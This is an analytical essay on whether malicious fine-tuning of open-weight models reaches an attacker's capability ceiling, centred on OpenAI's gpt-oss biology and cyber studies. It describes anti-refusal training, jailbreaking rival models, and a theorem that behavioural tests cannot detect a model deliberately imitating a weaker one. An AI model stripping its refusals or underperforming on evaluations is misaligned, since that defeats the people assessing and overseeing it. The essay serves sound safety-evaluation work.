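# How to judge whether fine-tuning has brought out all the dangerous capability an attacker could reach

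## What it means to say that fine-tuning has reached an attacker's ceiling

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download them, run the model on private machines and alter it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. Users can switch off the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals or add harmful skills. The developer cannot watch them do this or recall the model. When an update of GPT-4o, a closed chat model, went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI reverted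 to the previous version. It cannot do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by another, usually stronger, model. In reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to success. An attacker can use any of these methods for anti-refusal training, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. Researchers call the result a helpful-only model. The same methods can also teach a model to do things it could not do before.

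Developers lose control of a model once they release it, so some play the attacker beforehand. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. To measure the worst case, it trained its own model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in fields such as biology and cyberattack. Elicitation is the broader term for getting a model to show the most capability it can, through prompting, tools or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The assessor is whoever runs the test, whether the developer, a government institute or an outside group.

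Suppose an assessor trains a model to be harmful, and its score climbs but stops rising before it reaches a level that would cause alarm. Releasing the model looks safe only if a real attacker would also have stalled at about that score, and the training run doesn't show whether one would.

### The attacker's ceiling and saturation

The attacker's ceiling is the highest capability that a specified attacker, with a given budget, skill and data, could get from a model. The phrase has no meaning without a specified attacker, because a student with one rented graphics processor and public data has a different ceiling from a criminal group that can hire machine-learning engineers.

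A little notation helps. Let M(a) stand for everything that attacker a could do to the model: each affordable combination of training method, data, scaffold and computing time. Let c(m) be the capability that results from doing m. Then the ceiling is

K(a) = the maximum of c(m) over all m in M(a).

An assessor tries a few members of M(a) and keeps the best result. Elicitation is saturated when more effort within the attacker's means would no longer noticeably raise capability, meaning that K(a) is only slightly above that best result.

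Enlarging M(a) can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so fine-tuning that has reached a weak attacker's ceiling may still fall short of a strong attacker's. A developer with private data and better training software may do things outside M(a), and its score may then exceed anything the attacker could reach. This overestimates the attacker's capability, which is the safer error. M(a) also grows after release, as methods improve and people share what they have made. Casper and colleagues note a growing precedent for fine-tuning open models for harmful uses and then sharing them, so a novice's ceiling includes whatever more skilled people have already uploaded.

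### What a flat training curve shows

The natural evidence for saturation is a curve of score against training effort that has gone flat. The most careful work on the shape of such curves in reinforcement learning comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on it, mostly training a model of eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted this formula to the results:

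R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, and R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from training. R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the rate the curve approaches as the run continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B at 2, close to the value fitted for the paper's own recipe, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, after which the curve looks flat. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the paper's longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

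A depends on the training recipe as well as the model. Khatri and colleagues found that the software generating the model's attempts and the software training on them computed slightly different probabilities. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas three repeated runs of one recipe differed by only about 0.02. An assessor who saw only the uncorrected run would have seen a smooth curve approaching 0.52, with no sign that a higher A was possible. Changing the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, also changed A by a large margin. Longer answers and larger batches (more problems per training step) both slowed the model's early progress but raised the level it finally reached.

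In the batch experiments, runs with small batches scored higher early on but lower later, so an assessor who chooses a recipe by comparing short trials may choose the one with the lower ceiling. The small-batch runs also stopped improving on outside benchmarks while they were still improving on held-out problems of the kind they trained on. A test of biology or hacking skill is usually an outside benchmark, so its scores can stop rising while the model is still learning.

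Some of the evidence in the same paper favours the assessor. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of the variants levelled off at about the same performance and differed mainly in how fast they reached it. So a good recipe seems fairly robust to single changes, and the plateau of a mediocre recipe is the greater worry. But the formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, and data is one of the main ways attackers differ from assessors and from each other.

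There is also some doubt about whether most runs get far enough to see a plateau at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the levelling-off late, far beyond the reach of most training budgets, and over the earlier range also fits a simpler law:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × log(C / C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of effort and B_lin is the slope. Under this law every doubling of effort adds the same amount, and there is no ceiling. Plotted against hours on an ordinary axis, such a curve still looks flatter and flatter. Both laws fitted the observed range almost perfectly, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.99. One of them has a ceiling and the other has none, so a close fit to the saturating formula is poor evidence that the model is near one. Extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the computing effort in mathematics and more erratic in coding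 and planning. An attacker with ten times the assessor's budget is well outside that range.

A training curve can also stay flat near zero and then rise sharply. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built puzzles in a programming syntax they had invented, so no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion parameters scored zero at pass@128, the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct programs, produced no improvement because a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. Rewarding partial success helped, but that run levelled off after about 100 steps with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Sun and colleagues then took a model warmed up on partial credit and switched it to the strict reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about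 450 steps before it learned to solve the puzzles and ended near 100%.

An assessor who had stopped at step 400 would have seen flat scores and reported that the model was incapable. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains this pattern theoretically for training on tasks of mixed length. While a model cannot yet do the long tasks reliably, its rare successes on them are lucky guesses, which carry no useful information for training. Meanwhile, practice on the shorter tasks keeps improving the model's internal features, even after its scores on those tasks stop rising. Once correct solutions to the longer tasks become common enough to affect training, the model masters those tasks quickly.

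No one knows how often this would happen with dangerous skills. The puzzles came with automatic test cases that made it easy to give partial credit, and laboratory troubleshooting has no scoring method as convenient. Sun and colleagues also report that on easier problems, or with weaker training set-ups, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what the model could already do. It would therefore be wrong to suspect that every flat training curve hides a jump in performance. Still, three training runs on the same model and the same puzzles ended with the model solving none, almost none and nearly all of them, and for hundreds of steps the successful run looked much like the failures.

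### Why a test score is a lower bound

A logical problem underlies these particular ones. An assessor can show that a model can reach a score of 42 by finding one procedure that gets it there. But the claim that matters for safety is that no attacker could get it past 42, and that claim covers every procedure in M(a). Nobody has tried most of those procedures, so the evidence for the claim always comes from a sample of them.

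*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) applies this to developers' own tests. It argues that a provider's evaluation measures only what the provider's prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget managed to bring out, and that a third party with a better scaffold, more computing power or different intuitions about the model can exceed it. In an extreme case, Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a small program and had a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) look for them. With a full pipeline of pattern-matching, prepared test inputs and crash detection, the system found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of them. The pipeline had been tuned against those same nine flaws, and Riegler and colleagues credit almost all of the success to the scaffold. The example therefore shows that a score describes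 a model together with its scaffold, and it is little evidence of hidden capability in the model itself. The paper also cites a comparison in which one unchanged model scored anywhere from 20% to 80% on a set of 89 computer tasks, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it was run in.

Treating the score as an upper bound requires four assumptions that the score itself does not establish. The assessor's attempts must come close to the best the attacker could make. The test must measure the skill the attack requires, since scores on a badly chosen test can stay flat while that skill grows. Methods must not improve much during the model's useful life. Finally, the model must not be deliberately underperforming on the test.

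*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines that last assumption from the evaluator's side. The theory describes any agent by the distinctions it can draw between inputs. For example, an examiner who can tell red from green but cannot see shades will never know if a pupil who does see shades answers as though they did not exist. But a pupil who cannot tell red from green must give the same answer to both, and fails as soon as the examiner asks about both. Passing a test therefore establishes a minimum for what an agent can distinguish, but never a maximum. Mahran proves that no evaluator relying on behaviour alone can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, and concludes that a safety case built on behavioural tests must assume the model's cooperation.

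The theorem is about distinctions, which Mahran considers necessary but not sufficient for a capability, and it describes a worst case. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in Mahran's terms produces a different agent, and that agent does not necessarily continue to conceal anything. Experimenters have used training to recover abilities from models built to hide them. If an open-weight model is not trying to deceive anybody, the assessment is more likely to fail because the assessor used a worse fine-tuning recipe than the attacker would.

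Riegler and colleagues admit that the lower-bound argument helps the case for keeping weights closed. If a provider cannot bound what others will elicit, restricting access is a reasonable precaution. They ask only that providers publish capability figures as lower bounds, disclose the conditions under which they elicited them, and, where weights will be open, do the elicitation before release, because they will have no control afterwards.

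### Measuring the distance to another model

If the ceiling itself is out of sight, an assessor can at least measure progress towards something visible. A reference model is a model whose score serves as a yardstick for how far the fine-tuned model could go. It may be a stronger model, or a twin whose training data nobody filtered. The gap recovered is the share of the distance between the starting model and the reference that fine-tuning closes:

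gap recovered = (tuned score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

For example, a model might score 30 before fine-tuning and 42 after, while the reference model scores 50. Fine-tuning would then have recovered 60% of the gap: (42 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 12/20.

The 60% figure puts the 12-point gain on a scale, since a gain of that size means little until one knows whether a comparable model scores 43 or 90. It does not show how close the model is to the worst case, because the reference score also came from somebody's elicitation and is therefore another lower bound. A tuned model can even beat its reference. In the same example, a score of 54 would give 120%. The percentage also depends on which reference is chosen, and against a reference score of 60, the same 42 counts as only 40% recovered. Dividing by the gap between the starting and reference scores also magnifies small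 errors. If the tuned score is uncertain by two points either way, the 60% could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and a narrower gap would make the range wider still.

### The effort that developers are supposed to make

Nobody can observe the ceiling, so the rules that apply to developers mostly call for matching an attacker's effort instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for judging whether a model is too dangerous to deploy without special safeguards, aims to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract. That means testing with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, the best scaffolds available and, if the weights will be released, fine-tuning. The target is the high end of what attackers could be expected to elicit. Even so, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than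 a ceiling".

OpenAI uses the result to help judge whether a model reaches its High threshold, the level at which the model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it deploys a High model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The argument for releasing an open-weight model therefore has to rest mostly on a finding that it stays below High after fine-tuning.

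OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the lower-bound statement and adds a safety margin. The company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This is a sensible response to the logical difficulty, but it leaves room to argue about what evidence is enough to rule it out. The rules are also still changing, as OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

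The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to match attackers' effort. The European Commission released the Code in July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. According to the text reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign the Code commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning among the listed techniques, and to at least matching the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk. Evaluators must also have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, engineers who can find and fix the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and enough time, which the Code suggests should be at least 20 business days in most cases. Qualified outside evaluators must normally run tests as well. According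 to Riegler and colleagues, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to enforce the Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models and to demand access to a model for its own evaluation.

None of these texts gives a way to tell when the match is good enough, and company policies are mostly vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers risk tolerances and thresholds, the median was 17%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only 39%. The grades measure written commitments, so a company might do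 better in practice. But they suggest that outsiders will seldom be able to tell from a developer's policy whether the developer matched its attackers.

The case for saturation therefore needs further evidence, and assessors have offered four kinds. If different training methods reach similar scores, the limit is less likely to come from any one method. If independent teams work on the same tasks, the gain from each new attempt gives some idea of how much is left to find. If a stronger model or an unfiltered twin takes the same test, the assessor can see how much of the gap between the original model and that one fine-tuning has closed. And if experts read the residual failures, the tasks that the model still fails after elicitation, they can identify the spurious failures, which are caused by something an attacker could easily fix, such as a broken tool or a refusal.

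## OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss: comparison with a stronger model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) the same day. The paper describes the company's malicious fine-tuning of the model, in which it trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattack. Gpt-oss was strongest in biology, and in that field the case for releasing it relied on a comparison with o3, a more capable closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold.

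### The attacker and the training

The attacker in this study has technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They can train gpt-oss a good deal further but have neither the expertise nor the computing power to build a model of its quality from scratch.

The second half of that assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford a lot of extra pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Wallace and colleagues added further reinforcement learning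 to a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, but did not try extra pre-training.

In other ways OpenAI was better equipped than its imagined attacker. It used the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models, along with private biology data that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble. Its result may therefore overestimate what that attacker could reach.

OpenAI began with anti-refusal training, which rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because its earlier work had found that browsing raised biology scores. The training data combined public and private biology questions with browsing tasks from deep research, OpenAI's web-research product. Early experiments had shown that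 the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, so OpenAI also built a dataset by having o3 plant errors in existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

### The tests and the scores

OpenAI ran four tests of its own. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions, each of which describes a published protocol containing a serious error, gives the failed result, and asks for the fix. TroubleshootingBench has 52 similar questions about procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not online. The errors are ones that people mostly learn about through lab work, and 12 experts with PhDs answered the questions to set a baseline. The tacit-knowledge test is multiple choice and covers things that are obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. Gryphon Free Response asks for long written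 answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model grades the answers against a rubric.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, supplied four more tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with particular pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers common laboratory methods. World-class Biology has 70 open-ended questions on expertise that only a few specialists have. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes these three tests as non-public, so the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training. The fourth test covers virology troubleshooting, and Wallace and colleagues used the 101 questions that need no image.

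The percentage scores below come from charts by Wallace and colleagues. Each gpt-oss column adds a step to the one before. The o3 column is for a version with refusals removed and browsing enabled.

| Test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss, refusals removed | With browsing | With biology data | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 |
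| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 20 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Human Pathogen | none given | 48.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 49.0 |
| Molecular Biology | none given | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
| World-class Biology | none given | 42.0 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 54.8 |

The human baselines are calculated in different ways. On the tacit knowledge test, 80% is the score for the experts' most common answers, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Wallace and colleagues also describe ProtocolQA's 54% as an 80th-percentile score, but OpenAI's model card describes it as a consensus score and puts the median expert at 42%. Experts average 22% on the full SecureBio virology test, which includes images. On a related set of 350 virology questions in the model card, every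 model beat the human average of 40%, and o3 scored highest.

Wallace and colleagues write that tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, but o3 is ahead in both the model card and the table. A one-point difference in either direction hardly matters here, because some of the confidence intervals are several points wide.

The middle columns show that the biology data added between 0.3 and 4.6 points on OpenAI's own tests, about two on average. On the three non-public SecureBio tests, it changed the scores by −0.6, +0.3 and −1.7. None of these differences means much alone, but together they suggest that the biology data helped a little on tests resembling it and not at all on the others. There may have been little capability left for training to bring out, or this dataset may have been too small or too narrow to bring it out. A single run on a single dataset is not enough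 to tell which.

Browsing and biology training together closed 95% of the gap between gpt-oss and o3 on Gryphon Free Response and 88% on tacit knowledge, but only 34% on ProtocolQA and 24% on TroubleshootingBench. On the Human Pathogen test, the two models started 0.3 points apart, so the percentage is meaningless.

### The argument from o3

OpenAI's reasoning has three steps:

1. o3 is below the High threshold in biology.
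2. Maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scores at or below o3.
3. Therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High as well.

This conclusion is about the model OpenAI trained. Extending it to models that attackers might train requires a further premise. Let T be the tuned model's score and H the score at which High begins on the same test. The comparison with o3 is meant to show that T is less than H. A safe release requires K(a), the attacker's ceiling, to be less than H, so an attacker must be able to improve on OpenAI's result by less than H − T. Outsiders cannot check this because they don't know H. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviewed the fine-tuning method before release, reports that OpenAI has internal thresholds for biology but has not disclosed them.

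Some evidence suggests that o3 was not far below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. METR describes it as close to High because it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI later did the same with gpt-5-thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, put the chance that o3 would in retrospect count as High at about 35%, and the chance for gpt-oss at about 25%, but still tentatively supported the gpt-oss release. These are one researcher's guesses. They rank the two models in the same order as OpenAI does, but Greenblatt rejects the claim that the tests rule out High.

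OpenAI also probably had not brought out everything o3 could do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the company tested o3 with its refusals removed but did not report fine-tuning it for particular fields. That is defensible for a closed model, since users cannot train its weights. But more training was clearly possible, because OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a product that runs on an early version of o3 optimised for web browsing.

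If more training would have raised o3's scores, Step 2 would be safer, because gpt-oss would be further behind, but Step 1 would be weaker, because a fully elicited o3 might have been High. How much this matters depends on why OpenAI judged o3 to be below High. If the reason was o3's test scores, then a model with lower scores on the same tests is also below High, whatever o3 might have scored with more training. In that case, o3 only stands in for a threshold that OpenAI could have published. If the reason was a wider judgement, that judgement may not apply to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's risk decisions as a holistic process that considers threat models and available safeguards, and a closed model has safeguards that an open one cannot keep.

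### How well the tests cover the threat

The High threshold in biology depends on the help a model gives novices, but none of these tests includes a novice or a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues call most of the tests benign proxies for the steps where an attacker would get stuck. A commenter with laboratory experience objected, in response to Greenblatt's post, that much of the necessary skill is manual, such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample, and is very hard to write down or measure.

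This objection weakens claims about absolute danger more than it weakens the comparison with o3. The comparison requires only that the model with lower test scores be no more useful to an attacker than the other. A skill that every test misses would change that ordering only if gpt-oss were better at it than o3. That seems unlikely, because gpt-oss cannot read images and its biology training targeted skills like those on the tests. If anything, such training inflates test scores relative to practical ability, so the comparison would overstate the danger of gpt-oss.

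A bigger difficulty is that the verdict depends on so few of the tests. Tuned gpt-oss, o3 and the rival open models all scored more than three times the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response, so that test no longer separates them. On tacit knowledge, tuned gpt-oss beat the 80th-percentile expert. The model card bases its finding on the remaining area, complex protocol debugging, where gpt-oss did not meet OpenAI's indicative thresholds.

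The tuned model scored about 14 points below the median expert on ProtocolQA, which is a large shortfall. The TroubleshootingBench result is less certain because each of the test's 52 questions is worth almost two points. The tuned model missed the expert mark by the equivalent of five or six questions, and o3 by about two. The mark also depends on roughly the third-best of 12 people. Running a model many times averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the luck of which 52 questions are on the test.

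The SecureBio results challenge the argument more. Averaged over the three non-public tests in the table, tuned gpt-oss scored 50.1% and o3 scored 50.4%. A later OpenAI model scored about 60% on the molecular-biology test in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, so flawed questions do not seem to have held all strong models at about the same level, at least on that test. So tuned gpt-oss had more or less caught up with o3 on these tests.

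Matching o3's score does not make gpt-oss High, but it removes the safety margin that a lower score would have provided. An attacker who improved on OpenAI's result by a few points would have a model that outscored o3. OpenAI's comparison does not cover such a model, so the argument would depend entirely on how far o3 was below High. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included design problems, tasks for AI agents and manual probing, suggests that some margin remains. According to the model card, it placed tuned gpt-oss below OpenAI's o3 models in overall reliability and depth, though it is hard to tell from that judgement how large the gap is.

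### Two checks on whether more was available

Wallace and colleagues made two checks in biology that bear on saturation. In one, they used more computing time by having the model answer each tacit-knowledge question many times independently and taking the most common answer. This did not improve accuracy.

Voting helps on a question only if the right answer is already the model's favourite. Take two questions with two options each, and suppose the model picks the right option 60% of the time on one and 40% of the time on the other. With three votes, the chance of a correct majority on the first question is

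0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

and on the second it is 0.352. The average was 50% before the vote and is still 50% after it. A flat result therefore means that asking again does not repair the model's errors on this test. Training or better tools could still change which answer the model favours.

OpenAI also tested how much an attacker might gain by restoring biology knowledge missing from gpt-oss. It had filtered hazardous biosecurity content out of the pre-training text, reusing a filter from GPT-4o, and had separately cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this halving. The two are close in general ability. By OpenAI's figures, gpt-oss scores 80.1% and o4-mini 81.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. If the halving had done much harm, o4-mini should have been better at biology.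 The team gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and found no such advantage. They suggest that extra pre-training on biology may therefore not give attackers a quick gain.

In the same paper, however, they acknowledge that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge of the world rather than from reasoning, and that adding the filtered documents back might bring gains beyond those of reinforcement learning. The o4-mini comparison does not resolve this concern, because it mainly tests the effect of halving the material on a subject. A model trained on half the documents would still see most of the subject, but a filter aimed at hazardous documents may remove every copy of a particular fact, and an attacker would be most interested in what the filter removed.

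The two models also differ in other ways. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall without web access, OpenAI reports 16.8% for gpt-oss and 23.4% for o4-mini, and attributes the difference to the smaller model's more limited knowledge. Comparing models that differ only in the filtering, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does, would better isolate its effect.

Greenblatt guessed that the filter had very little effect, since gpt-oss showed no obvious weakness in virology, but gave about a 40% chance that the effect was big. If the effect was small, attackers have little to restore, though the filter also gave the public little protection. If it was big, the fine-tuned model's scores understate the capability an attacker could reach by training on the removed documents, and the assumed budget would pay for a considerable amount of that pre-training.

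### The comparison with rival open models

OpenAI also argued that attackers would gain little from gpt-oss because other open-weight models were already about as capable. It compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which it had fine-tuned for biology. On OpenAI's own tests, these three models also had no web access, and the team used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) when they refused to answer.

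Browsing alone could have raised the rival models' scores substantially. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 26.7% on World-class Biology without browsing, while Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing added, scored 43.1%. The rivals' scores are therefore well below what an attacker could get from those models, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

Comparing a tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals does not weaken the claim that gpt-oss adds little, and may even strengthen it. If untuned rivals come close to tuned gpt-oss, tuned rivals would presumably come closer or overtake it. But the untuned rivals did not come close on every test. On ProtocolQA, tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2% and the best rival 23.8%. On TroubleshootingBench, tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% and the best rival 18.4%, a statistically significant difference. The finding about High depends on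 these two protocol tests. Even the released version of gpt-oss, without browsing or biology training, beat all three rivals on both.

Comparing these models with their rivals also cannot show that any of them is safe. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could bring open models to High without any single release looking like a large step. The abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 concludes only that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited", which is a claim about how much gpt-oss adds to existing risk.

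### What the biology test left untried

Wallace and colleagues do not formally test for saturation. They plot scores against training steps, and several scores rose substantially during the run, but they do not estimate where the biology curves would level off or report a larger run. Reinforcement learning was also the only training method they pursued in biology, though they briefly tried supervised fine-tuning in the cyberattack half of the study.

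OpenAI names several ways its test may have fallen short of the maximum capability an attacker could reach. Its training data was fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, because collecting such data takes careful work by specialists. The missing documents may also have held the model back. The scaffolds were basic, giving the model little more than a browser or a terminal. Other researchers have had better results from scaffolds that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to other copies of the model. An attacker could also add specialised software, combine several models, or have one model choose the best of many answers.

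OpenAI also acknowledges limits in its measurements. How gpt-oss compares with other models or with experts varies by test, and there may be risks that none of the tests covered. The scores also don't reflect how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it invents facts, either of which could matter to an attacker choosing between models.

A better scaffold is probably the easiest of these improvements for an attacker to get, because it needs no training and people can share it freely. The table shows roughly how much one tool can add. Browsing raised gpt-oss's score by 7.6 points on World-class Biology, but only 3.1 on ProtocolQA and 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench. To match o3, an attacker would have to gain another 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench.

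## OpenAI's cybersecurity test of gpt-oss: several methods, similar scores

OpenAI used a single training method in the biology half of its gpt-oss study. In the cyberattack half, Wallace and colleagues tried several ways of improving the model, and none raised its scores by much. Similar scores from different methods may mean that the limit lies in the model and that an attacker would reach the same limit. How strongly they support that conclusion depends on how different the methods were, because methods with a shared weakness will also stall at about the same level.

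### The challenges and the simulated networks

Most of the testing used capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player must break into a program, take software apart or crack a cipher to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Wallace and colleagues collected public challenges from competitions and sorted most of them into high school, collegiate and professional levels. They trained the model on 264 challenges from the high school, collegiate and uncategorised sets, and kept the professional set for the final test. They used the model's score on Cybench, a public benchmark of similar challenges, to decide when to stop training.

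The model worked at a command line on an isolated machine with common security tools, and could browse the web. People publish solutions to competition challenges, so OpenAI had o3 compile a list of sites that carried solutions or source code, and blocked those sites. It also blocked individual pages containing the flag or, in most cases, the challenge's name. Wallace and colleagues did not see the model use its browser to cheat.

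A harder test used five simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. In one, it had to move between several machines behind an online shop. Wallace and colleagues rate four of the networks as easy and one as medium, and consider all five simpler than a real company's systems.

OpenAI had no human baseline, but expected that a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the challenges. It thought a low score would strongly suggest that a model lacked skills needed to carry out attacks on its own, but a high score would not prove that the model had reached the High threshold. The reference model was again o3. OpenAI judged o3 well below High in cybersecurity, so the comparison started with a larger safety margin than in biology.

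### What reinforcement learning added

After reinforcement learning on the 264 challenges, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on the professional set than before, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. OpenAI reports in its model card that the trained model scored three percentage points below o3, and describes the two as comparable.

The intervals that Wallace and colleagues report as 95% intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled scores, so they cover only 90%. The resampling also varied the attempts but kept the challenges fixed, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty from which challenges happened to be on the test. Correcting both problems would widen the intervals and make the small gain harder to distinguish from no gain.

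The choice of metric also matters. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. The standard estimate of pass@k, from n attempts of which c succeeded, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With n = 16 and k = 12, one success in 16 already earns 75% of the credit for a challenge, and two successes earn 95%. Training that raised the model from two successes to fourteen would therefore add only five points on that challenge. An attacker who gets one try at a live system would care a great deal about such a change, and pass@12 would barely register it. It registers new skills much better, provided that the model goes from never solving a challenge to solving it at least occasionally.

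OpenAI explains the small gain by comparing it with biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. In the cyber tests, gpt-oss never refused, even before training, and a browser did not seem to help. According to a model that OpenAI used to classify the attempts, the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of them and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. The block on whole sites may account for part of this, because it also removed ordinary technical material that an attacker could read.

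### Imitating a stronger model and choosing between next steps

Wallace and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning. They ran a precursor to o3 on the high school and uncategorised challenges, kept only the runs that found the flag, and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. This form of distillation brought no improvement.

One possible reason is that another model wrote the examples. Training a model on text it would be unlikely to write itself can disturb how it reasons. So the team had gpt-oss reword each message while keeping the steps of the solution, then trained it on the reworded runs, but this brought no improvement either.

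These two results are weaker evidence of a ceiling than they seem. Distillation usually works well when the teacher is much better than the student, but o3 was only three points ahead of the trained gpt-oss on the professional set. If o3's precursor was no better than o3, even perfect imitation would have raised the score by only a few points, which this test could hardly detect. The examples also came from the easier challenges, and keeping only successful runs would have weighted them further towards problems the precursor found easy.

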